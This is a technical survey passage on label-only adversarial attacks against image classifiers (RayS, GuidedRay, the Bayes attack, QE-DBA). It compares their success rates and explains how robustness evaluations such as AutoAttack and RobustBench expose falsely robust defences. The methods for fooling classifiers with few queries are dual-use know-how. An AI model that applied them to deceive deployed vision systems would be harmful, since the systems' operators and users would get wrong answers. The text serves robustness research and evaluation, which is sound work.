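The table gives targeted success rates after 1,000 and 5,000 queries, on 1,000 images per dataset. The attacked models were a ResNet-50 for each CIFAR dataset and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. Bounce is a boundary-search attack from 2024. Every attack except RayS received one target image.

| Dataset | ε | RayS | HopSkipJump | Bounce | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
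| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.1% / 38.9% | 8.7% / 51.8% | 10.8% / 69.5% | 31.3% / 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 0.6% / 3.0% | 1.4% / 16.6% | 1.8% / 26.1% | 5.3% / 30.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 0% / 0% | 18.3% / 35.5% | 15.6% / 29.0% | 24.6% / 40.2% |

The ImageNet limit is four times the 0.05 limit in the untargeted tests of RayS and DPAttack, so these perturbations can be much easier to see.

Most of GuidedRay's gain over RayS comes from how it finds a starting point. With random block flips in place of RayS's search, GuidedRay still reached 69.5% on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries. The better search added another 11.5 percentage points. Starting RayS from a single unaltered target image brought only a modest improvement on CIFAR-100.

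On ImageNet, finding an initial ray is also the main limit. GuidedRay found a ray for 42.0% of pictures within 10,000 queries and completed the attack on 40.2% within 5,000, so few attacks failed after finding a ray. With 30 target images instead of one, the success rate after 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%, though the rival attacks didn't get the extra images.

The difficulty comes partly from using only sign vectors. HopSkipJump and Bounce can start at the target image, so they always have a point with the right label. Their success rates were still rising at 5,000 queries, and with one target image they might overtake GuidedRay on ImageNet at larger budgets. The comparison omits Sign Flip, which can also start from a target image and did well in its own targeted tests, though with larger query budgets and different networks.

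Adversarial training was still an effective defence. Against two CIFAR-10 models trained this way, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 1.3% for the best competing attack.

GuidedRay also has an untargeted version, which uses noisy copies of the original image to find a starting point. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, it succeeded on 28.5% of images, compared with 23.0% for RayS. On ImageNet with ε = 0.03, both succeeded on 67.6%.

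## Bayesian optimization when only a few hundred queries are allowed

Sign-OPT uses 200 queries for a single gradient estimate, and a failed check in RayS doesn't influence later steps. An attacker with only a few hundred queries would like every answer to inform every later choice. Bayesian optimization tries to do this by fitting a statistical model to all the results so far and using it to choose the next query.

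### Predicting untried points

The model is usually a Gaussian process. For any untried point x, it gives a normal distribution over the unknown value there, whose mean is the prediction and whose standard deviation is the uncertainty. The attacker first chooses a prior mean m and a kernel k, a function that says how strongly the values at two points should vary together. The kernel is largest for points that are close to each other. After n measurements, Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives the mean and variance as

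μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

where y lists the n measured values, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the n tried points, and K is the n by n matrix of kernel values between the tried points themselves. The variance depends on where the attacker has measured but not on the values measured there.

An acquisition function then scores every untried point, and the attacker queries the one with the highest score. The most common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new value would beat the best one so far, counting a worse value as zero. If smaller values are better, and D is the best value so far minus μ(x), it equals

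EI(x) = D · Φ(D/σ) + σ · φ(D/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. (Frazier's printed formula, which is for maximization, is right only where the prediction is no better than the best value so far.)

Suppose a single number t controls the direction of a perturbation, and the attacker has measured a boundary distance of 4 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 2. Let the prior mean be 3 and the kernel exp(−(t − t′)²), which makes the prior standard deviation 1. The model then gives:

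| t | Predicted distance | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 | 2.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The score peaks near t = 2.6, where the predicted distance is still low and uncertain enough that the true distance could be even lower. The attacker measures the distance there, updates the model and repeats.

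### Why it fails on raw pixels

According to Frazier, most successful applications of Bayesian optimization have at most 20 dimensions, far fewer than the 150,528 values in an image. In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the squared distance between two random points is d/6 on average. With the kernel from the example, points that far apart have a correlation of 0.85 in one dimension, 0.04 in 20 dimensions and practically zero in 150,528, where the attacker learns nothing about other random points from a measurement. A wider kernel restores the correlation, but the squared distances between random points in the image space vary by only about 0.3%, so the model can hardly distinguish untried points.

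*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) compared standard Bayesian optimization with random search in attacks that use the model's scores. On MNIST, with 784 dimensions, Bayesian optimization needed 1,589 queries on average and random search needed 1,971. On CIFAR-10, with 1,024 dimensions, they needed 2,563 and 3,222. Bayesian optimization therefore saved only about 20% of the queries. The paper's own method needed 216 and 341 because it uses the Gaussian process only to estimate the gradient near the current point, but it still relies on scores. Attackers who see only labels have instead reduced the number of dimensions.

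### The Bayes attack

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayesian optimization in a method called the Bayes attack. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker searches for a perturbation between 5 and 18 pixels wide with three colour channels, then enlarges it to the size of the image by repeating each value. At 18 by 18 pixels, the search has 972 dimensions, and each value fills a patch about 12 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image.

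For L2 limits, the attacker searches over Fourier components, the strengths of the waves that add up to an image. The attacker sets all but the lowest frequencies to zero, then applies the inverse Fourier transform to get pixels. Shukla and colleagues chose these two mappings because each preserves the norm it is used with, so the attacker can enforce ε in the small space.

One round of the attack works like this:

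1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the perturbations tried so far.
2. Find the small perturbation with the highest expected improvement.
3. Shrink it to fit within ε, convert it to a full-size perturbation and add it to the image.
4. Query the model. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise add the failure to the data.

The attack starts with five random perturbations. For L-infinity, the attacker draws their values from a standard normal distribution and clips them to [−ε, ε]. With ε = 0.05, about 96% of the clipped values are exactly +0.05 or −0.05, so the first queries are close to random sign vectors made of coarse patches.

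### A model fitted to failures

The quantity that the Bayes attack models is the label outcome itself:

f(δ) = 0 if the label of x₀ + δ is wrong, and −1 if it is still the original label

Here the Gaussian process models a two-valued signal rather than the boundary distance g(θ), which varies with direction. The attack stops at its first success, so every perturbation selected using the model enters the data with the value −1.

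The model can therefore learn only where the attack has failed. If the attacker fits the prior mean to data that are all −1, the fitted mean is −1 and the model predicts −1 at every untried point. D is then zero everywhere and expected improvement reduces to 0.40 · σ(x), so the attacker queries the most uncertain point. In the one-dimensional example, failures at t = 0 and t = 2 would make t = 5 the best of the four candidates, whereas the measured distances favoured t = 2.5. If the prior mean is above −1, the prediction rises with distance from the failures, which also pushes the next query away from them.

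Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their objective has the same value at every point in the initial phase, but reply that the model still tracks uncertainty and so avoids querying close to earlier points. That is true, though it only spreads the queries evenly through the small space. Because the values are identical, they can't show which failures came close to the boundary or which patches matter most.

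An earlier version of the attack, which uses the model's scores, doesn't have this problem. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, modelled the log-probability of the best wrong class minus that of the original class. One failed query might return −4 and another −0.5, and the attacker would then search near the second. With labels alone, both would count as −1. At an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the score-based version fooled Inception-v3 on 81.6% of images within 200 queries, while the label-only version fooled it on 44.3% within 1,000. The gap was smaller on ResNet-50 (74.2% with scores, 67.5% with labels alone), and on VGG-16 the label-only version did better (78.5%, against 63.0% with scores), perhaps because of its larger query budget.

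Even with scores, the attack often made little use of the model. The median successful attack took six queries on all three networks, five random and one chosen using the model. Six is the minimum, because the printed algorithm doesn't check whether a random perturbation has already worked. For many images, almost any coarse pattern evidently succeeds at this limit.

### Results within 1,000 queries

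Shukla and colleagues tested the label-only attack on 1,000 images per dataset, excluding any the model already misclassified. The table gives success rates under L-infinity limits with at most 1,000 queries.

| Task | ε | Bayes attack | Sign-OPT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 44.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 70.4% | 31.9% | 12.6% |
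| MNIST | 0.3 | 90.4% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.1 | 48.9% | 3.5% | 0% |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.3 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 0% |

The lead is large, but Sign-OPT and OPT mainly minimize L2 distortion, and Sign-OPT can make at most four or five gradient estimates with 1,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues mention RayS but didn't run it. RayS is probably the stronger attack at 1,000 queries, since it fooled ResNet-50 on 89.5% of images at the same limit and budget in the DPAttack experiments, although those experiments used different images.

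The Bayes attack is more competitive at the very start. Its successful attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 46 queries, so at most a tenth of them took more than 460, and the second half of the budget added no more than about seven percentage points to the success rate. A search that spreads out without learning much would produce this pattern, succeeding early on easy images and rarely on the rest.

The paper claims that the Bayes attack needs 10 to 20 times fewer queries than its rivals, but the averages behind this claim leave out failed attacks. On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT's successful attacks averaged 660 queries, about 14 times as many as the Bayes attack's. If every failure counts as 1,000 queries, the averages become 965 for Sign-OPT and 356 for the Bayes attack, a ratio of 2.7.

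The L2 tests are fairer to the other attacks. They also include a version of Sign-OPT that searches the same kind of Fourier space. These are the success rates on ResNet-50, again within 1,000 queries:

| L2 limit | Bayes attack | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT, Fourier space | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.1% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 37.2% | 24.7% | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 43.5% | 56.0% | 28.4% |

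At a limit of 20, restricting Sign-OPT to the small Fourier space was enough to close more than half of its gap with the Bayes attack. On VGG-16, this closed nearly all of the gap, with success rates of 70.8% for Sign-OPT and 72.0% for the Bayes attack. In another test on ResNet-50, replacing the low-frequency waves with random vectors halved the Bayes attack's success rate, to 33.3%.

Shukla and colleagues credit the low query counts to Bayesian optimization. They didn't report how many queries random perturbations from the same small space would need, so it remains unclear how much the Gaussian process contributes beyond the choice of space.

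### QE-DBA: modelling the boundary distance

*QE-DBA* (Zhang, Ahmed and Yu, 2024) instead fits the Gaussian process to the distance to the decision boundary. Its method and main result match those of *BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2021), an earlier preprint by two of the same researchers that gives the details.

The attacker searches over a short list of numbers, z. A generator S turns z into an image-sized pattern, and dividing the pattern by its length gives the direction θ = S(z)/‖S(z)‖. The attacker then minimizes g(θ) over z. They measure each distance with the same coarse search and binary search as in OPT. (The preprint's pseudocode swaps the two branches of the binary search, the same slip as in the RayS paper.)

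With this objective, the model can learn from the first direction measured. A direction with a distance of 8 is better than one with a distance of 15, even if both are far above the limit. The distances can also be less precise than in OPT, because a Gaussian process needs only a rough estimate of how good each direction is.

Each observation takes several queries. At ten queries each, a budget of 300 allows only 30 observations. Rays that never cross the boundary are another difficulty. Zhang and Yu assign them a maximum distance, such as the distance between a black and a white image, which is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A few values of 388 among others near 10 could badly distort a model designed for smooth changes.

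The preferred generator makes Perlin noise, a cloudy or banded pattern used for textures in computer graphics. In the main comparison, the search had only three dimensions, well within the usual range for Bayesian optimization. On ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the attack reached a smaller median distortion within 1,000 queries than HopSkipJump or OPT. Zhang and Yu report that it converges within 200 queries and that the older attacks need over 15,000 to match it. They cite the HopSkipJump paper for the 15,000 figure, but their own plots compare the attacks only up to 1,000 queries, so the 75-fold reduction in queries is less certain than the attack's lead within that range.

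Zhang and Yu compared their label-only attack with two score-based attacks that use Bayesian optimization, at an L-infinity limit of 16/255 (0.063) and with 300 queries. With three-dimensional noise, the label-only attack succeeded on 84% of images and its score-based counterpart on 89%. With a 48-dimensional space of enlarged patterns, the label-only attack succeeded on 29% and its counterpart on 51%. Zhang and Yu attribute the wider gap to the queries that the label-only attack spends on measuring distances, which leave too few observations to model 48 dimensions.

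The attack's success depended heavily on the generator. In a separate test, it succeeded on 87% of images with Perlin noise, 55% with nearest-neighbour patches and 27% with smoothly interpolated ones. Even without a search, a fixed Perlin noise pattern fooled the model on 26.9% of images at the same limit, compared with 11.9% for nearest-neighbour patches. As with the Bayes attack, much of the success comes from searching among patterns that tend to fool image classifiers anyway.

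### The cost of more observations

The formulas for the mean and variance require solving a system of equations with the n by n matrix K. The standard method takes about n³/3 multiplications, so doubling the number of observations means about eight times as much work. With 200 observations, this is under three million multiplications, which a computer finishes almost instantly. With 10,000, it is over 300 billion. The attacker also has to repeat the calculation many times while adjusting the kernel, and again after new queries.

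Zhang and Yu found that the running time of attacks based on Bayesian optimization climbed as the number of queries grew, while each iteration of HopSkipJump and OPT took constant time. They describe the time as quadratic, which is correct for adding one observation without changing the kernel, but refitting the kernel takes cubic time. Their own attack slows down less because it uses several queries for each observation. They recommend it where queries are expensive or likely to attract attention, and suggest refining its result with a gradient-estimating attack.

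Running time also matters when testing a model against a deadline. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) measures both running time and query counts for a label-only attack. The attack still reduces the number of dimensions first, but then uses an evolutionary search instead of a Gaussian process.

### What the small space leaves out

A 972-dimensional space has less than 1% as many dimensions as a 224 by 224 colour image. With enlarged patches, all values of one colour within a patch must change by the same amount. If the best perturbation raises one pixel and lowers its neighbour in the same patch, the attacker can't produce it with any number of queries.

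Let s be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside the small space. If the boundary is flat, the shortest L2 perturbation in that space is 1/√s times as long as the shortest one overall. A space that contains a quarter of the squared length therefore requires a perturbation twice as long. A random space of 972 dimensions would contain only about 0.65%, so the perturbation would have to be about 12 times as long. Choosing waves or patches therefore relies on the model being sensitive to coarse patterns.

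In the score-based experiments on MNIST, searching all 784 dimensions did worse than searching a smaller space, but nine dimensions were too few. On ImageNet, the score-based Bayes attack performed best with budgets below 200 queries, but two other score-based attacks did better above 1,000.

Later work on small budgets also includes attacks that make early progress without a Gaussian process. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) introduced TEA, a targeted attack that uses edge information to move an image of the target class quickly towards the original. TEA outperformed HopSkipJump and several newer boundary-search attacks at budgets below 1,000 queries.

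## Using RayS to check claims of robustness

A defence can look robust merely because it disrupts the attacks used to test it, most of which rely on gradients or scores. A label-only attack can sometimes expose these falsely robust models. *RayS* reports a test of five defences, three of which were much weaker than white-box attacks had suggested.

### How a loss can mislead an attack

All five defences are forms of adversarial training. The standard version looks for network weights w that solve

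min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; w) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on each training image x with label y. The attack is usually PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the total change within ε. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked image correctly. Training can achieve this by moving the decision boundary away from the images, which makes the network robust. It can also achieve it by making PGD miss adversarial examples that still exist, in which case the network only appears robust.

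PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the original class. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1) · ∇Z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇Zᵢ

with the sum over all the wrong classes. Suppose there are two classes with logits of 5 and 3, so that p_y is 0.88. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the label unchanged for every image, but the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

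*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. The model's robust accuracy was 79.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy and 40.2% under a set of stronger attacks. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

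A gradient can also send an attack in the wrong direction without vanishing. The margin loss compares the original class's logit with the largest other logit, so its gradient has two parts, one from each logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes cases where these parts point in opposite directions and the larger one determines the attack's direction. The attack may then keep lowering the original class's logit while the largest other logit also falls, and never reach a wrong label.

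The boundary distance g(θ) doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, because it depends only on where the predicted label changes. RayS starts from points that already have a wrong label and reduces their distance from the original input, so it doesn't have to follow a gradient out of the original class's region.

### Five defences under RayS

Chen and Gu tested five publicly available networks on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. One network used standard adversarial training, another used TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, and the other three used newer variants with better reported results. Sensible Adversarial Training stops the inner attack as soon as the network mislabels the image. Feature Scattering generates its training examples without labels, and Adversarial Interpolation alters the training labels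 along with the images.

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under each attack. PGD-100 takes 100 gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss. CW-100 is the same procedure with the margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Square Attack has access to the model's scores and also uses a margin loss.

| Defence | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-100 | Square | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
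| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two networks, RayS was slightly weaker than the white-box attacks, as expected of an attack with much less information. On the other three, it was far stronger. Adversarial Interpolation looked 19 percentage points more robust than TRADES under PGD-100 but 10 points less robust under RayS.

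The Sign Flip paper's experiments also cast doubt on the claimed robustness of Feature Scattering. In the RayS study, HopSkipJump also reduced Adversarial Interpolation's robust accuracy further than PGD-100 did, though only to 70.5%.

### What a lower result proves

To verify an adversarial example, the evaluator only has to check that the perturbation is within ε and run the model once to confirm that the label is wrong. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the example, and a white-box attacker could have found it too, since they can also run RayS.

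If RayS leaves fewer images correctly classified than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples. On Adversarial Interpolation, CW-100 left 689 of the 1,000 images correctly classified and RayS left 469, so CW-100 missed adversarial examples within the limit for at least 220 images.

If RayS doesn't give a lower result, the evaluator learns nothing about whether the white-box test was adequate. Both attacks may have come close to the true robust accuracy, or both may have missed it by a wide margin. The second case can easily arise, as it did with other label-only attacks in the study. Robust accuracy on Adversarial Interpolation was 84.2% under Sign-OPT, well above the 75.3% under PGD-100, so an evaluator who had used Sign-OPT as the check would have seen no sign of a problem. HopSkipJump would have missed the problem with Sensible Adversarial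 Training, where robust accuracy was 66.6% under HopSkipJump and 60.1% under PGD-100.

Comparing the attacks image by image is a more sensitive check than comparing totals. RayS may fool the model on fewer images overall than PGD and still succeed on some where PGD fails. An evaluator should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

The results don't strictly establish which defence is best, either. Chen and Gu conclude that the three newer defences are not truly more robust than adversarial training or TRADES. However, every figure in the table is an upper bound, and a better attack might have lowered the figures for the two older defences further. Stronger attacks later provided the support this conclusion needed.

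### Average decision boundary distance

Robust accuracy depends on a single chosen perturbation limit, ε. At ε = 0.031, an image whose nearest decision boundary is 0.030 away counts as a failure, just like an image whose boundary is 0.005 away. Chen and Gu therefore also report the average decision boundary distance (ADBD), which they define as the average L-infinity distance from all test images to their nearest decision boundaries.

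Suppose model A's decision boundary is 0.005 away from half of its images and 0.040 away from the other half, while model B's distances are 0.030 and 0.040. Both have a robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 0.031, but their ADBDs are 0.0225 and 0.035, because B's more vulnerable images are farther from the boundary. The average can also hide differences. A third model with distances of 0.005 and 0.065 has the same ADBD as B, although half of its images are as close to the boundary as A's more vulnerable images.

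Unlike ADBD, the average distortion that many papers report covers only successful attacks, so it can't exceed ε. For attacks that use their full allowance, it almost equals ε. To estimate ADBD, the attacker has to keep shortening the ray after reaching ε and include the images on which the attack failed.

What an attack measures is only an upper estimate of the true ADBD. Each adversarial example shows that the nearest boundary is no farther away than that example, but a nearer one may lie in a direction the attack didn't try. The estimates for a single model can differ widely:

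| Defence | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 0.170 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Feature Scattering | 0.175 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.169 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Sign-OPT's estimate for the same adversarially trained network is more than five times as large as RayS's. An ADBD figure therefore means little without the name of the attack and its query budget. Chen and Gu found that the RayS estimates stopped changing after about 10,000 queries, but this shows only that RayS had stopped finding improvements, which would also happen if the search were stuck in a local optimum.

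RayS estimates a lower ADBD for the three newer defences than for the two older ones, and their robust accuracy is lower too. The ADBDs of the newer three are within 0.002 of each other, although their robust accuracies differ by more than four points.

Chen and Gu describe ADBD as valid only for hard-label attacks, because attacks that maximize a loss within a fixed ε don't look for the nearest boundary. But that reason concerns an attack's goal rather than its level of access to the model. A white-box attack that minimizes the size of the perturbation can also estimate ADBD, and would often give a tighter estimate.

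### The same defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 as a minimum test for new defences. It combines four attacks that need no tuning for the model:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy. APGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress slows and restarts from the best point so far.
2. APGD on a rescaled margin loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, also aimed at nine classes in turn.
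4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The rescaled loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The attack tries to push this ratio below zero. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first belongs to the original class, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it unchanged.

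Croce and Hein tested networks trained with the same five methods, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These networks are probably the same ones as in the RayS study, since the clean accuracies differ by at most 1.3 points, which is within the range expected from a sample of 1,000 images. The perturbation limits were also almost identical, at 0.031 or 8/255.

| Defence | RayS | DLR, any class | DLR, each class | FAB, any class | FAB, each class | AutoAttack |
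|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.0% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 57.3% | 54.0% | 53.1% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 42.5% | 48.4% | 35.9% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| Feature Scattering | 44.5% | 49.0% | 37.3% | 40.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 46.9% | 49.4% | 37.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 36.5% |

AutoAttack confirms that the three newer defences are weaker than the two older ones, but it also shows that the RayS estimates of robustness were 4 to 10 points too high for all five. Part of the 10-point gap on standard adversarial training may come from the sample or from a different copy of the network. Accuracy for that defence was 50.6% under PGD-100 in the RayS study, but only 44.8% under APGD with the same loss in Croce and Hein's.

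A network with ordinary training has a robust accuracy of zero under AutoAttack, so the newer defences' accuracy of about 35% is a real improvement. But it is much lower than the 57% to 69% their papers reported.

### Is distance a better guide than a loss?

Chen and Gu suggest that RayS found adversarial examples that other attacks missed because distance ranks unfinished attacks better than a loss does. Suppose a model gives the original label a probability of 0.60 for each of two altered images. For the first image, the most likely wrong class has a probability of 0.39. For the second, nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.40 equally. Both images have a cross-entropy loss of 0.51, although the first is much closer to being misclassified. If an attacker instead compares two points on the decision boundary, the one closer to the original image is the better adversarial example.

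Some of their results support this. SignHunter, a score-based attack that uses the cross-entropy, left a robust accuracy of 67.3% on Feature Scattering, close to the 70.4% from PGD-100. Square Attack and CW-100, which use a margin loss, left 55.3% and 54.8%. Attacks that shared a loss got similar results whether or not they computed gradients, so bad gradients alone can't explain the gap between the two pairs. RayS and Square Attack both work without gradients and search for perturbations with large changes to each pixel, yet RayS did better with less information.

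The AutoAttack results show that attacks guided by a loss can work well on the same models. On all three falsely robust networks, APGD with the DLR loss did better than RayS when it targeted each class in turn, but worse when it could pursue any wrong class. Switching from the untargeted to the targeted version lowered robust accuracy by about 12 points on these networks, but by less than 2 on the two older ones. The targeted version used nine runs and the untargeted one five, but if the extra runs were the main cause, they would presumably have helped on the older networks too.

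These figures suggest that the attacks often moved toward a class whose boundary was not the closest. An untargeted margin loss compares the correct class only with the wrong class that currently has the largest logit, even if the boundary with another class is closer. RayS accepts any wrong label at every query, so its search is not steered toward one class.

FAB is a further test because it minimizes distance while using gradients. Untargeted FAB beat untargeted DLR by 8 to 10 points on the three falsely robust networks and by less than 1 point on the others, as Chen and Gu's explanation would predict. But untargeted FAB also considers the boundaries with all the wrong classes at each step. When both attacks targeted each class in turn, FAB's advantage disappeared, and DLR did slightly better on two of the three networks. So distance helps mainly because it lets the attacker choose the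 class well, and an attacker using a loss can do as well by trying every class.

The distance to the decision boundary can also be a poor predictor of where a search will end, because the direction with the shorter distance may be a local optimum.

### What evaluators recommend now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They found that the earlier leaderboard Chen and Gu had built with RayS tended to overestimate robustness, even compared with the defences' own papers. *RobustBench* also uses the one-way check, but with Square Attack instead of RayS. If Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box attacks' result, the software warns that the evaluation may be unreliable.

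The rule came from kWTA, one of the defences that Sign Flip had also exposed. Its paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack's white-box attacks left robust accuracy above 28%, and adding Square Attack reduced it to 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it further to 7.4%. The first Square Attack run had revealed a problem but still overstated the model's robustness by more than 11 percentage points.

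*RobustBench* remains the usual reference. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench's current documentation recommends AutoAttack together with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and describes the two as complementary.

Recent RobustBench entries show that AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. In the spring of 2026, the top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a best-known robust accuracy of 73.7%. It was a large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an adaptive attack lowered its accuracy to 73.1% by replacing a difficult part of the network with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Another defence, based on differential equations,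 fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when evaluators added adversarial examples made on a related network.

A label-only attack is therefore best used as an additional check. It is most useful where a model's gradients are zero or hard to compute, but even there its failure isn't evidence of robustness.

### Defences that answer at random

Some defences add random noise to each input before classifying it, so the same image can receive different labels. This interferes with ray search, which treats every label as reliable.

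Suppose a ray meets a flat boundary at a right angle, at an L2 distance of 1.00, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every pixel. Most of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, and the component perpendicular to it also has a standard deviation of 0.02. A query at distance 0.95 returns a wrong label only 0.6% of the time, compared with 31% at 0.99. Binary search therefore works normally until it gets within a few hundredths of the boundary, where the answers become little better than random. A single wrong answer makes the search discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and it never returns to that half.

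OPT estimates the slope by subtracting two such distances and dividing by β = 0.005. Independent errors of 0.02 in each distance therefore produce an error of nearly 6 in the estimate, which can easily exceed the slope itself.

Sign queries are affected even more because they test points very close to the boundary. If a tilt puts the tested point 0.001 beyond the boundary, the answer is right only 52% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker would have to repeat the query about 1,700 times and take the majority answer. Sign-OPT averages over many directions, so it doesn't need every answer to be right, but the useful part of its estimate shrinks to about 4% of its former size.

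Errors can also build up in RayS. If a fast check returns a wrong label by chance, the attacker accepts the flip and may record a distance that is too short. All later checks use that shorter distance, and further chance errors can only shorten it. The attack may then report success on an image that the model nearly always classifies correctly. On a randomized model, a low RayS result is therefore not reliable evidence until the evaluator has queried each final image repeatedly.

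In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed this kind of defence, mainly for score-based attacks. They showed that the defence's effectiveness depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's test steps. An attacker can respond by taking larger steps, though these make the search less accurate, or by repeating queries and averaging the answers. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers per point reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% within the same limit of 10,000 queries.

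The measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack. When Qin and colleagues added noise to an otherwise undefended CIFAR-10 network, one attack failed on 5% of images, Square Attack on 11.6% and a third on 68.8%, even after they had tuned each attack to the defence. An evaluator who ran only the third attack would think the network fairly robust.

Label-only attacks can also be adapted to randomised defences. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) modified HopSkipJump to use more queries when the model's answers are noisier. They report that the randomised defences they tested offered almost no extra robustness against the modified attack, *PopSkipJump*.

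Croce and Hein attacked a randomized CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 82.4%. Square Attack left a robust accuracy of 78.6%, even though it averaged 20 answers before accepting a change. Adding white-box attacks that averaged 20 gradients at each step reduced it to 45.6%. A high score under RayS would have been weak evidence that this model was robust, because the noise could have stopped the search without removing the adversarial examples.

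For this reason, Croce and colleagues exclude randomized models from their leaderboard. They add that robust accuracy needs a different definition when the label can change between runs. An evaluator could, for example, count an attack as successful only if most of 100 new queries with the altered image return a wrong label.

Random noise can still be useful to a service that wants to make attacks take more queries. In one of Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, averaging ten answers per point raised the attacker's success rate from 52% to 66%, but it also raised the average number of queries in a successful attack from 1,448 to 5,763.

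## How these attacks compare with each other and with score-based attacks

The table compares the main label-only attacks that search for a short path to the decision boundary. A dash in the last column means the attack is supported by experiments rather than by a theorem about the search.

| Attack | What a query tests | Directions | Norm | Goal | Surrogate | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
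| OPT | one point on a ray, to measure g(θ) | continuous | mainly L2 | both | no | reaches a stationary point if g is smooth |
| Sign-OPT | whether a small tilt shortens the distance | continuous | mainly L2 | both | no | a weak bound on the gradient |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, Prior-OPT | the same, including tilts along surrogate gradients | continuous | mainly L2 | both | yes | accuracy of a single estimate |
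| ARS-OPT, PARS-OPT | the same, from a look-ahead direction | continuous | mainly L2 | both | PARS-OPT only | fast convergence if g is convex |
| Sign Flip | whether the label stays wrong after shrinking or flipping | mostly signs | L-infinity | both | no | – |
| RayS | whether flipping a block shortens the distance | signs | L-infinity | untargeted | no | local optimum, given enough queries |
| ADBA | which of two flips reaches the boundary sooner | signs | L-infinity | untargeted | no | – |
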